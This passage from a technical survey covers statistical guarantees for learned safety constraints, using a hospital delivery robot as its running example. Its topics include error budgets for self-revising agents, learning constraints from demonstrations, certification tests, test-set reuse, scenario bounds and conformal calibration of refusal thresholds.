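With δ at 5%, the first revision gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), successive terms cancel and the total never exceeds δ. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a schedule limits the chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement, even when each proposal depends on what happened before. The schedule must count every attempt, including failed ones, and each test must remain valid given that history. The simplest way to keep the tests valid is to use fresh examples for each revision.

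For the committee's three-edit revisions, this takes few examples. The first revision needs 1,780, the tenth 2,180 and the hundredth 2,632. Proving that a revision improves on the current rules takes many more. By Wu and colleagues' formula, a test with a 90% chance of approving a one-point gain in accuracy needs about 236,000 paired comparisons at the first attempt and 368,000 at the tenth.

Their simulations show the same trade-off. Without a shared error budget, 3% to 4% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement over 40 rounds. A shared budget cut this to at most 0.2%, but it used more evidence and accepted fewer useful changes, so the final systems performed worse. Almost all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference. In another simulation, adopting changes after only eight comparisons each led 76.5% of runs to adopt something harmful, but testing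 each change at a fixed 5% level removed those errors as well as a shared budget did. The value of a shared budget therefore depends on how harmful a mistaken approval would be.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Its test requires gains on previously failed tasks to outweigh possible losses on the rest. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks and a revision could lower its performance on the others by two points, the repairs must add more than 1.8 points to its overall score. The guaranteed gains accumulate over successive revisions but eventually run out. An agent that fails only 1% of its tasks cannot gain enough to pass the same test, unless its designers measure each revision's actual losses instead of assuming the largest possible loss. *SafeEvolve* (2026) makes such losses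 easier to trace by changing one component at a time and running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

All these guarantees need stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual error control over successive updates fails if the data change over time. Revisions may also enlarge the hypothesis class. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies when a system that rewrites itself can still learn. According to the summary of its result in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), guarantees that hold for every distribution survive only if one fixed capacity limit, such as a maximum VC dimension, covers every class the system could reach. A committee stays within such a limit if it only flips settings on a fixed list, but not if it can keep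 adding new rules.

### A claimed limit on endless self-modification

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that a classifier cannot approve a system's changes to itself indefinitely while keeping total risk finite. Let fₙ be the probability that the classifier approves the nth change given that the change is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it approves the change given that the change is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the fₙ to be finite and the sum of the aₙ to be infinite, and proves that under certain conditions no classifier meets both requirements.

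The proof assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any set of readings with a positive chance of coming from a safe change also has a positive chance of coming from an unsafe one. It also assumes that the overlap stays the same over time and that a certain measure of the difference between the two distributions is finite. Then aₙ is at most C × fₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is below 1. In one of Scrivens's examples β is 2/3, so if fₙ shrinks as 1/n², aₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3) and the sum of the aₙ is finite.

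The theorem covers only risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens concedes that a slower schedule, such as 1/(n ln² n), may satisfy both conditions. That schedule does satisfy both for the bell-shaped distributions in the paper's main calculations, because the best classifier's approvals then add up to infinity. So even with overlap, finite total risk does not by itself force useful approvals to stop.

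Scrivens also calculates how many approvals are possible in a finite run of a million changes. If the fₙ sum to 1 and the distributions' centres are one standard deviation apart, the best classifier approves about 87 safe changes. If the centres are five standard deviations apart, it approves about 597,000. The first result matters for systems with severe overlap, such as the three physical control systems Scrivens measured, which had separations below 0.1.

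More evidence can increase the separation. Suppose an unsafe change is one that permits at least 1% of unsafe cases, and the hospital approves a change only if it refuses every case in a fresh unsafe test sample. Under the schedule above, the first change needs 369 test cases and the thousandth needs 1,682. The total risk stays below 5%, and every change that permits no unsafe case passes. The test results still overlap, but the overlap shrinks as the samples grow, so this meets both of Scrivens's conditions. However, the first thousand changes together require about 1.5 million unsafe cases. Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for tests with bounded evidence, and they too warn that their result doesn't imply that every safe learning system must stop improving.

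Without the overlap assumption, the conclusion fails, even if safe and unsafe changes are not fully separable. If 10% of safe changes fall in a region that contains no unsafe ones, a classifier that approves only that region has fₙ = 0 and aₙ = 10% for every n.

Scrivens's proposed alternative works this way. It starts from a controller verified as safe with some margin, calculates how far the controller's parameters can move without using up that margin, and approves any change within that distance. Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that all eighteen classifiers it tried on a neural controller failed, while the distance check made no false approvals. But the check is also a yes-or-no rule based on the parameters, and the region it approves contains only safe changes. The overlap assumption therefore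 cannot hold for the full parameters, only for the coarser summaries that the classifiers received. A classifier that also received the distance could apply the same rule, which is safe because of the proof about the region.

The check can approve any number of changes, but all of them must stay close to the original controller. For a language model with seven billion parameters, Scrivens calculates that the safe distance is about two training steps. Going further requires verifying a new starting point.

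The hospital's rules have a simpler region of this kind. A revision that only switches rules on can't create a false permission, so the hospital can approve it without testing any unsafe cases. Such a revision may make the robot refuse more safe trips, though. The hospital needs evidence of safety only for revisions that switch a rule off.

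## Learning constraints from demonstrated behaviour

A hospital that is about to buy its first delivery robot has no robot logs to label, but its porters already push trolleys through the same corridors. Their behaviour contains information that labels on single cases would not. For example, a porter who always takes a longer route probably has a reason to avoid the shorter one. Some limits concern behaviour over time, such as a rule that a robot may occasionally pass close to a visitor but should not follow one down a corridor.

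### From single cases to whole policies

In a demonstration, the unit of data is a trajectory or a policy. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one trip. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Policies can involve chance, so the same policy may produce different trajectories.

Most of this research models the task as a constrained Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it is going, who is nearby), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function scores progress on the task. One or more cost functions assign costs to undesirable events, and each has a threshold. A policy is safe if the expected total of each cost stays within its threshold. These totals usually discount future costs by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between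 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within 0.8 metres of a person. With γ = 0.9, the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the threshold is 0.5, the robot complies even if it stays too close for the whole of one trip in twenty, provided it keeps its distance on the other nineteen. With a threshold of zero, it complies only if it always keeps its distance. The meaning of "safe policy" in this literature therefore depends on the threshold, which is worth checking.

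### Shorter paths that nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers an unknown constraint from the detours that demonstrators take to satisfy it. The method assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance, and that the demonstrator minimised it as far as the unknown constraint allowed. Any path that does better on this measure while reaching the same destination within the known limits, such as top speed, must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. Each safe demonstration therefore provides examples of unsafe trajectories without anyone having to perform them.

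An unsafe trajectory is less informative than an unsafe case, because it shows only that at least one of the places it crosses is unsafe. The method divides the space into cells and searches at random for paths that score better on the task's objective than the demonstrated ones. It then looks for a map in which every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every better-scoring path crosses at least one unsafe cell. The most useful paths differ from a demonstration in only a few cells. If a better-scoring path differs in a single cell, that cell must be unsafe.

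Chou and colleagues give the example of a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible constraints, or about 33.6 million.

| Demonstrations | Constraints still possible, safe paths only | Constraints still possible, with inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations cross 17 cells and leave eight unvisited, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. The inferred unsafe paths prove that six of the eight are unsafe, and that at least one of the other two is. More demonstrations can't settle which, because no lower-cost path crosses only one of these two cells.

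This doesn't let a cautious robot go anywhere new. All eight unvisited cells may still be unsafe, so the closure is still the 17 visited cells. But the hospital now knows that at most one of the eight refusals is false.

A robot that avoids only the cells proven unsafe takes a bigger risk, because demonstrations can't prove every unsafe cell unsafe. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, demonstrations can prove cells unsafe only in the outermost layer of the forbidden region, which is Δx thick. Any path that goes deeper also crosses this layer, so the layer could be the only unsafe part. Avoiding the whole layer would keep the robot out of the region, but demonstrations usually prove only parts of the layer unsafe. When the cost is distance, for example, a straight demonstration proves no cell unsafe, because no shorter path exists.

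The method also depends on the demonstrator's efficiency, because a porter who detours to chat with a colleague could make the learner forbid a harmless corridor. If a porter's path may cost up to 10% more than the best safe one, only paths that cost less than the porter's cost divided by 1.1 are certain to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues tested a probabilistic version on people steering a simulated car. They treated paths below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and reduced that probability steadily to zero as the cost rose to the demonstrated level. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments.

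### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Often nobody knows what a demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that works without this information. Its safety guarantee requires only that the demonstrated policies are safe.

CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature averages, the expected discounted totals of quantities such as time spent close to a person. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these quantities, with unknown weights. Each constraint is then a flat boundary in the space of feature averages, and a policy is safe if it lies on the permitted side of every boundary.

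Suppose one porter's policy averages 4 units of time close to people and 20 units of fast driving, while another's averages 12 and 4. If the robot tosses a coin before each trip to decide whom to copy, it averages 8 and 12. This point is midway between two safe ones, so no flat boundary can exclude it while permitting both porters' policies. The same holds for every mixture of demonstrated policies, and for any new policy with the same averages as a mixture. The averages of all these mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations.

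No larger set has the same guarantee, because for every policy outside the hull, some set of constraints permits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. The hull is therefore also a closure, but of policies rather than single cases. Its flat sides become the learned constraints, and the robot can then use an ordinary planning or learning method to find the best policy within them for any new task. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models.

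### How many demonstrations, and how many trips

The hull may still exclude far too many safe behaviours, as it did for safe cases on a circle. To obtain a bound, Lindner and colleagues assume that each demonstrator maximises a reward that is also a weighted sum of the features. Some corner of the true safe set is always optimal for such a reward, and a region with flat sides has finitely many corners. They also assume that the demonstrations show these corners. Once the hull contains a corner, the robot can earn the full reward on every task for which that corner is best.

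The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. If the safe set has at most N corners, the probability that a new task falls short of its best safe reward is at most δ once the number of demonstrations k satisfies

k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N).

With 20 corners and δ at 10%, this gives 1,058 demonstrations. Eight linear limits on four features can produce at most 20 corners, though the robot's physical limits may add more. Here δ applies only to lost reward. If the feature averages are known exactly, the hull permits no unsafe policy, however few demonstrations there are.

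The bound is much looser than necessary. If a new task needs a given corner with probability p, the chance that it needs this corner and none of the k demonstrations has shown it is p(1 − p)^k. As with the elimination of false rules, this is never more than about 1/(2.718k). Summing over 20 corners shows that 74 demonstrations are enough. However, the number of corners can grow quickly. Sixteen limits on eight features can produce 660 corners, which raises the number of demonstrations needed to about 2,430.

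Lindner and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect demonstrators, who are more likely to choose better policies but don't always do so. With 20 corners, four features, γ = 0.9 and a moderate sensitivity to reward (β = 1 in their formula), the bound is about 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The proof also treats a probability density as a probability, but someone choosing from a continuous range of policies will almost never choose one exactly at a corner. The bound therefore gives little reassurance about real porters.

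The learner also has to estimate each policy's feature averages from a limited number of trips. The published formula for this number divides by 1 − γ, but the proof leaves unsquared a term that the inequality it uses (McDiarmid's) requires it to square. With that corrected, and with every cost between 0 and 1 per step, the number of trips needed for each policy is

ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²),

where n is the number of true constraints and k the number of demonstrated policies. Here ε is an amount of excess cost rather than an error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any threshold by more than ε.

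With eight constraints, 74 policies, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the hospital needs 46,897 trips per policy if ε is 0.1 (1% of the largest possible total cost). That is about 3.5 million trips in all, which would take more than 47 years to collect at 200 trips a day. Raising ε to 1 reduces the number to 469 trips per policy, and collecting them for all 74 policies would take just under six months. But if the threshold is 0.5, as in the example of the robot that stays too close to people, an allowed excess of 1 triples the limit to 1.5.

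A more cautious learner can keep only policies that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the averages. This restores full compliance with high probability, but the set of remaining policies may be empty when there are few trips, and finding it takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

### Why a learned reward can be unsafe

Inverse reinforcement learning is an older way to learn from demonstrations. It infers a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, then trains the robot to maximise that reward.

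Lindner and colleagues show that this can fail even with two actions. Suppose the hospital has two lifts, and the robot may use each for at most half of its trips. The only safe policy is to pick a lift at random with equal odds. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both lifts equally, since otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the more valuable one. But then always taking lift A is also optimal, and it breaks the limit.

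Learning one penalty to add to every task's reward doesn't solve the problem, because no single penalty can make random choice between the lifts optimal in every task. If one task gives the same reward for either lift, the penalties for the two lifts must be equal. If another task gives one point more for lift B, the penalty for lift B must be one point higher.

Lindner and colleagues compared the methods on grids of 100 cells, with 20 goals, ten cells with limits on how often the robot could visit them, and four constraints. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. It also stayed safe when the goals changed, and when the robot's moves became reliable after previously going astray at random 20% of the time. Three variants of inverse reinforcement learning broke the constraints,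 including one that knew the true rewards. A simple imitator, which picks the best demonstrated policy for each new task, did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the moves became reliable, when it became unsafe.

The second test of CoCoRL used a simulated crossroads. The true constraints allowed a car to speed in up to 20% of steps, drive too close to others in 20%, leave the road in 10% and collide in 5%. That collision limit would probably be too high for a hospital robot. CoCoRL stayed within these limits and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, since crashes also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances.

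CoCoRL also learned to drive straight ahead from demonstrations of only left and right turns, and it stayed safe when the surrounding drivers became more aggressive. These results are encouraging, but each comes from only five random seeds and artificial demonstrations. The learner was also given the four features that mattered in advance. Lindner and colleagues note that, with all the features, it would need more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the others are harmless.

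### Constraints that carry over to new tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) criticises CoCoRL for making the robot replay mixtures of old behaviour, which could work very badly on a new task. This criticism applies when the features record how often the robot takes each action in each state, because the hull then contains only mixtures of the demonstrations. The car could learn to drive straight on because, with four safety features, the hull contains every policy with acceptable averages, including policies for routes that nobody demonstrated.

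But to use few features, someone must know that they are the right ones. More demonstrations would not reveal a missing feature, as with a rule missing from the committee's list.

Kim and colleagues assume instead that the learner knows the reward for each task. Their algorithm alternates between looking for a constraint that the expert satisfies but the robot's current policies break, and training the robot to earn as much reward as it can within that constraint. As in Chou and colleagues' work, the learner infers what is forbidden from rewards that the expert passed up.

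A learner that sees only one task can end up forbidding everything the expert did not do. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot could pass through the walls of a maze but was penalised for doing so. A learner trained on one task invented walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate learners and combining their answers also failed. A single learner trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, and its policies matched the expert's reward and safety.

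Kim and colleagues give two conditions for safe transfer to tasks the learner has not seen. In one, every expert uses the constraint's whole allowance, so each expert policy lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Enough sufficiently different policies then determine the boundary, just as two points determine a line. By their count, this takes as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, so a grid of 100 cells with five actions would need 500 optimal policies.

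The other condition is statistical and asks for less. If tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner only has to estimate how each candidate constraint performs on average over tasks. The number of tasks needed is of order

T² × ln(|F|/δ) / ε²,

where T is the length of a task, |F| the number of candidate constraints and ε the error allowed in each estimate. If the committee's 2²⁰⁰ constraint sets were the candidates, estimating every average to within 1% of its range would take about 712,000 tasks by Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for such estimates. Kim and colleagues then prove that, averaged over new tasks, the robot is nearly as safe as the experts and earns nearly as much. On a rare task, it could still do much worse.

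Even this number is incomplete, because it is a count of tasks calculated as if the learner knew each expert's average behaviour exactly. Kim and colleagues list among their limitations that they "ignore all finite-sample issues". A hospital would have to estimate those averages from trips, as in CoCoRL.

### Exploring to find the constraints

The learner may also not know how its actions affect the world, in which case it has to explore. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, it infers the constraints from what it finds and from an expert's choices. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) bounds the number of steps this takes. In each state it visits, the learner observes what an expert would do in that state and where its own action leads. If an action would bring more long-term reward than the expert's choice but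 the expert never takes it, the learner infers that the action would violate a constraint.

Many cost functions can explain the same expert, so the goal is to recover the whole set of them. Every true explanation must have a learned one close to it, and the reverse, with distance measured by the total cost they predict. An algorithm called BEAR explores wherever its estimates are most uncertain. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs at most

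σ² × S × A / ((1 − γ)² × ε²)

steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the allowed error in total cost.

This requirement becomes large once we calculate σ, which contains another factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and grows as the expert's preferences become harder to detect. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, γ is 0.9, rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, and the smallest nonzero difference in long-term reward between an available action and the expert's choice is 0.1. With ε also at 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹³ steps. Raising γ to 0.95, which doubles the horizon, multiplies this by more than 70. Yue and colleagues do not derive a lower bound, so a better algorithm or proof might reduce the number considerably.

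Their other algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might turn out to be optimal. In tests on four small grids, it needed fewer steps than BEAR and four standard exploration strategies, but in two of the grids the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones. The learner looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour, so it misses any that the expert had no incentive to break. For example, it would not learn a rule against entering the operating theatre if none of the demonstrated deliveries would have been quicker through the theatre, and a later delivery might well be quicker that way.

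Exploration can be dangerous. BEAR does not limit constraint violations during learning, and PCSE allows some, so both are better suited to a simulator than to a hospital ward.

### Exploring safely with yes-or-no answers

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes an algorithm called SABRE that takes no unsafe action even while it learns. Between trips, the robot may ask an overseer whether an action is safe in a state it has already seen, so each label again covers a single case. The true safety rule must belong to a known class of finite VC dimension, and the robot must start with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still.

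SABRE keeps every rule in the class that agrees with the overseer's answers so far, and permits only policies that are safe under all of those rules. Using only those policies, it trains the robot to reach states where the remaining rules disagree about some action. The overseer then labels those actions, which enlarges the set of permitted policies and lets the robot explore further. After a fixed number of rounds, SABRE trains the robot on its real task.

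A simpler robot could pursue its real task from the start, fall back on its safe policy whenever it is unsure, and ask about those states later. This is just as safe, but the robot might seldom meet the states that matter and so learn very slowly. Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot loses at most H × U in reward to remaining uncertainty, where H is the number of steps in a trip and U is the highest probability, under any truly safe policy, of meeting a state with a disputed action. With 300 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and U at 1%, the robot loses at most 3 of a possible 300 points. SABRE reduces U directly by seeking out states with disputed actions.

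Under further technical assumptions, the numbers of trips and questions both grow only polynomially, with questions growing more slowly. The overseer judges only states that the robot has seen, so nobody has to imagine a robot with a negative load, as they would with the triangle method for sloping limits. Yes-or-no answers still carry less information than measurements, because they leave every case between the known safe and known unsafe ones unresolved. If the overseer could say how far each action was from the limit, the robot could extrapolate a linear rule well beyond the states it had tried, even with some noise in the readings.

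## Certifying a learned constraint set

A hospital can test its finished constraint set on new cases before the robot starts work, whether it learned the set from labelled cases, a revised draft or demonstrations. Testing takes far fewer examples than learning. Under the counting argument, learning the committee's rules took 14,163 cases because any of 2²⁰⁰ constraint sets might have matched the labels by luck. A test checks only the one set the hospital plans to install, so ln|H|, the term for the number of sets, becomes zero.

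### Testing one fixed set

Suppose a constraint set misjudges at least 1% of cases. The probability that it judges n independent fresh cases correctly is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 5% once

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

If a constraint set makes no errors on 299 fresh cases, this supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, meaning that a set with an error rate of 1% or more would pass at most one such test in twenty. The chance that a passing set is good is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad sets the hospital tests.

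For other tolerances, n is close to 3/ε. Certifying an error rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean cases, and certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million, or 41 years of trips at 200 a day.

Good sets often fail a test that allows no errors. A set with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, still makes a mistake somewhere in 299 cases about one time in four. The hospital can instead allow k errors and choose n so that

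sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(n − i) ≤ δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the probability of at most k errors when the true rate is exactly ε.

| Errors allowed | Fresh cases needed | Chance of passing if the true error is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
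| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 7 | 1,312 | 66% | over 99% |

The hospital has to choose the row before it starts testing. If it instead tests 299 cases and extends the test to 473 when it finds one error, a constraint set with a 1% error rate has a 7.6% chance of passing.

The same formula gives the Clopper–Pearson interval for the error rate after a test. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the rate at which k or more errors would have a 2.5% chance. With no errors, the one-sided upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

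*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests of language models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, which puts the interval at 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the interval is for the rate per prompt, whereas users receive single responses. Nobody can work out the rate per response from the published count.

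Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose the hospital takes ten cases from each trip, and errors within a trip have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 299 cases provide about as much evidence as 157 independent ones. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate, but positive correlation always makes a bad system more likely to produce a clean result.

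### Testing for false permissions

A test on random cases measures only the total error, so if one case in 1,000 is unsafe, a constraint set that permits everything has a 74% chance of passing the 299-case test. To show that the robot permits fewer than 1% of unsafe cases, the hospital needs 299 fresh unsafe cases, and the constraint set must refuse them all.

At 200 trips a day, those cases take about four years to occur at one hospital, or about eleven weeks if twenty similar hospitals pool their logs. The cases needed for learning would take one hospital 194 years.

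The closure's guarantee of no false permissions depends on the true safe set belonging to the hypothesis class, but this test doesn't. If the closure permits even one unsafe case, that assumption is false. If it refuses all 299 unsafe cases, false permissions are limited to 1%, even if the assumption is wrong.

Uneventful trips after installation can't replace this test, because they include only cases that the robot permitted. They could show that fewer than 1% of permitted cases are unsafe, but in this hospital that would be true even if the set permitted everything.

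### Using a test set more than once

When a constraint set fails, its developers will want to test the next version on the same cases. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how large a test set must be to stay reliable when reused this way. In one of their schemes, developers learn only whether each version passed, and they stop using that test set once a version passes.

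While the developers are still using the test set, every answer they have received is "fail". Their 50th version can therefore depend only on 49 failures in a row, which they could have planned for in advance. With a limit of 100 versions, at most 100 constraint sets can ever be tested on these cases, so each is allotted a hundredth of the failure probability. Solving 0.99^n ≤ 0.05/100 gives 757 clean cases, only about two and a half times as many as for a single version.

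If developers keep testing new versions after one passes, each result can be "pass" or "fail", so 100 versions have up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories. Dividing the failure probability by that number gives a test set of 7,195 cases, far fewer than the 75,700 needed in total if every version had a new test set.

Neither count holds if the developers see which cases a version got wrong. Suppose a version misjudges 5% of all cases, including 38 of the 757. The developers could add an exception for each of the 38, and the next version would pass without an error. Its true error rate would still be about 5%, because new readings practically never repeat old ones. A list of failed cases has far more possible values than "pass" or "fail", so the number of versions that the test results could lead to no longer has a useful limit. The hospital can still show developers the failed cases if it moves them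 to the training data and collects new ones for the test.

Adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies such reuse, develops ways to give developers useful answers that reveal little about individual test cases. One is to report only pass or fail, and Renggli and colleagues base their count on an argument from a method called Ladder. Another is to add random noise to each reported score. The number of cases needed then grows only with the square root of the number of scores, but it also grows as 1/ε². For 100 versions at a 1% tolerance, this requires on the order of 100,000 cases, so the hospital would do better with pass or fail.

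Comparing two versions takes fewer labels, because only the cases where they disagree need labelling. If a new version changes at most 10% of decisions, Renggli and colleagues need 2,188 labels to estimate the change in accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence.

### Certificates from the training examples

Some learned constraint sets can be certified without a separate test. The scenario approach, a method from control engineering, provides such a certificate when a few examples determine the result. An engineer samples N situations, called scenarios, and chooses the best design that meets the requirement each one sets. The theory then gives an upper bound on the probability that the design will violate the requirement set by a new scenario.

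For the box of four measurements, each scenario is a safe case, the requirement is that the box contain it, and the design is the smallest box that contains them all. A safe case that falls outside the box breaks the requirement and is a false refusal. At most eight examples determine the box, those with the lowest or highest reading on each measurement, and the learner would get the same box without the others.

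This property is called sample compression, an idea that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, show how it leads to the scenario guarantees. Choose any eight of the N examples and draw the box that they determine. The other N − 8 examples played no part in drawing it, so they act as a fresh test. If the box refuses more than ε of safe cases, they all fall inside it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − 8). There are C(N, 8) ways to choose the eight, so the probability that the learned box is bad is at most

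C(N, 8) × (1 − ε)^(N − 8).

At the usual tolerances this takes 6,202 examples, which is worse than the 4,061 from the elementary argument with eight strips.

#### The binomial tail

A tighter formula is available when exactly one group of d examples determines the result. Margellos and colleagues prove that the probability of an error above ε is then exactly

sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i).

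We can see why by learning an interval of safe speeds. If we record each speed as the share of safe cases that are slower, the examples are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The N examples cut this line into N + 1 gaps, and the learned interval excludes the two end gaps. By symmetry, any two gaps have the same chance of adding up to more than ε, so we can consider the top two instead. They add up to more than ε exactly when at most one example lies in the top ε of the line. The probability of this is the binomial sum with d = 2. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) reaches the same result by direct calculation. The interval therefore needs 473 examples, the same number as a fresh test that allows one error.

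For the box, d is 8 and the formula gives 1,312 safe examples, the same number that a fresh test allowing seven errors needs. This is less than a third of the elementary count, because the binomial formula limits only the total of the eight strips, while the elementary count limits each strip to an eighth of the tolerance.

Sometimes fewer than eight examples determine the box, for instance when the fastest trip also has the heaviest load. The formula then gives an upper limit instead of an exact value. This limit holds because the learning problem is convex, meaning that averaging the end points of two boxes that contain all the examples gives another box that contains them.

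The error is typically below 1%. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, note that when every sample has the full number of determining examples, the error follows a Beta distribution with mean d/(N + 1), or about 0.6% for a box learned from 1,312 examples.

Romao and colleagues also allow the learner to discard examples. The hospital might distrust the most extreme trips in its log, remove the eight that determine the box, and fit a smaller box to the rest. Under Romao and colleagues' conditions, the sum's upper limit rises from 7 to 15, so the hospital needs 2,306 examples to keep false refusals below 1%.

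#### When several groups determine the result

Nondegeneracy requires that only one smallest group determine the result. Version B often violates this requirement, because two trips with hot soup in an occupied lift remove the same rule, so either could replace the other. The problem also isn't convex, so the binomial formula can't be used for a list of rules.

Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, proves a bound that doesn't need nondegeneracy. It applies to any stable learner that ignores the order of the examples, such as one that returns the closure. The bound is

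C(N, d) × (1 − ε)^(N − m) / C(m, d),

for whichever m between d and N makes it smallest.

For the box, the best m is 800. If eight examples determine the box for all N, they also determine it for any batch of 800 that contains them. Within such a batch, every group of eight is equally likely to be the one that determines the box, so each has probability 1/C(800, 8). The remaining N − 800 examples serve as the fresh test. When N is 1,700, the full set contains about 424 times as many groups of eight as the batch does. Multiplying that ratio by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, which is about 0.000118, gives just under 5%.

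| Argument for the box | Safe examples needed |
|---|---|
| Basic compression bound | 6,202 |
| Eight separate strips | 4,061 |
| Berger's bound | 1,700 |
| Binomial tail | 1,312 |

The improvement doesn't help with the 200 rules, because explaining which rules the learner removed may take up to 200 examples. Berger's bound then gives about 23,600 examples, more than the 14,163 from counting. Compression is most useful when a handful of examples determine the result, however many constraint sets are possible.

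A learner without a compression scheme may still have a guarantee. In *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, Berger and Jungers (2025) construct reliable scenario methods that have no such scheme. They also construct reliable methods with infinite VC dimension, which would rule out a guarantee in ordinary classification.

### Calibrating a refusal threshold

Many learned filters give each case a danger score and refuse it when the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold from the scores of n fresh unsafe cases. It multiplies the tolerated miss rate by n + 1, rounds down to get k, and sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains.

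Suppose the tolerance is 10% and the lowest scores among 19 unsafe cases are 0.31, 0.44 and 0.52. Then k is 10% × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.44. A new unsafe case is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks when it is added to the other 19. The robot permits it only if it ranks among the lowest two, which has a probability of 10%.

At a tolerance of 1%, the hospital needs at least 99 unsafe cases. With fewer, k is zero and the robot has to refuse everything. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) handles the same problem in a program that may reword a robot's instructions. Its method calibrates only on harmful rewordings, and when there are too few of them, the program leaves every instruction unchanged.

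The guarantee requires independent cases from one distribution and a score fixed before calibration. It also holds only on average over the samples the hospital might have drawn. With 99 unsafe cases and a threshold at the lowest score, the average rate of false permissions is 1%. But a particular hospital's threshold has a 37% chance of permitting more than 1% of unsafe cases, and a 5% chance of permitting more than 3%.

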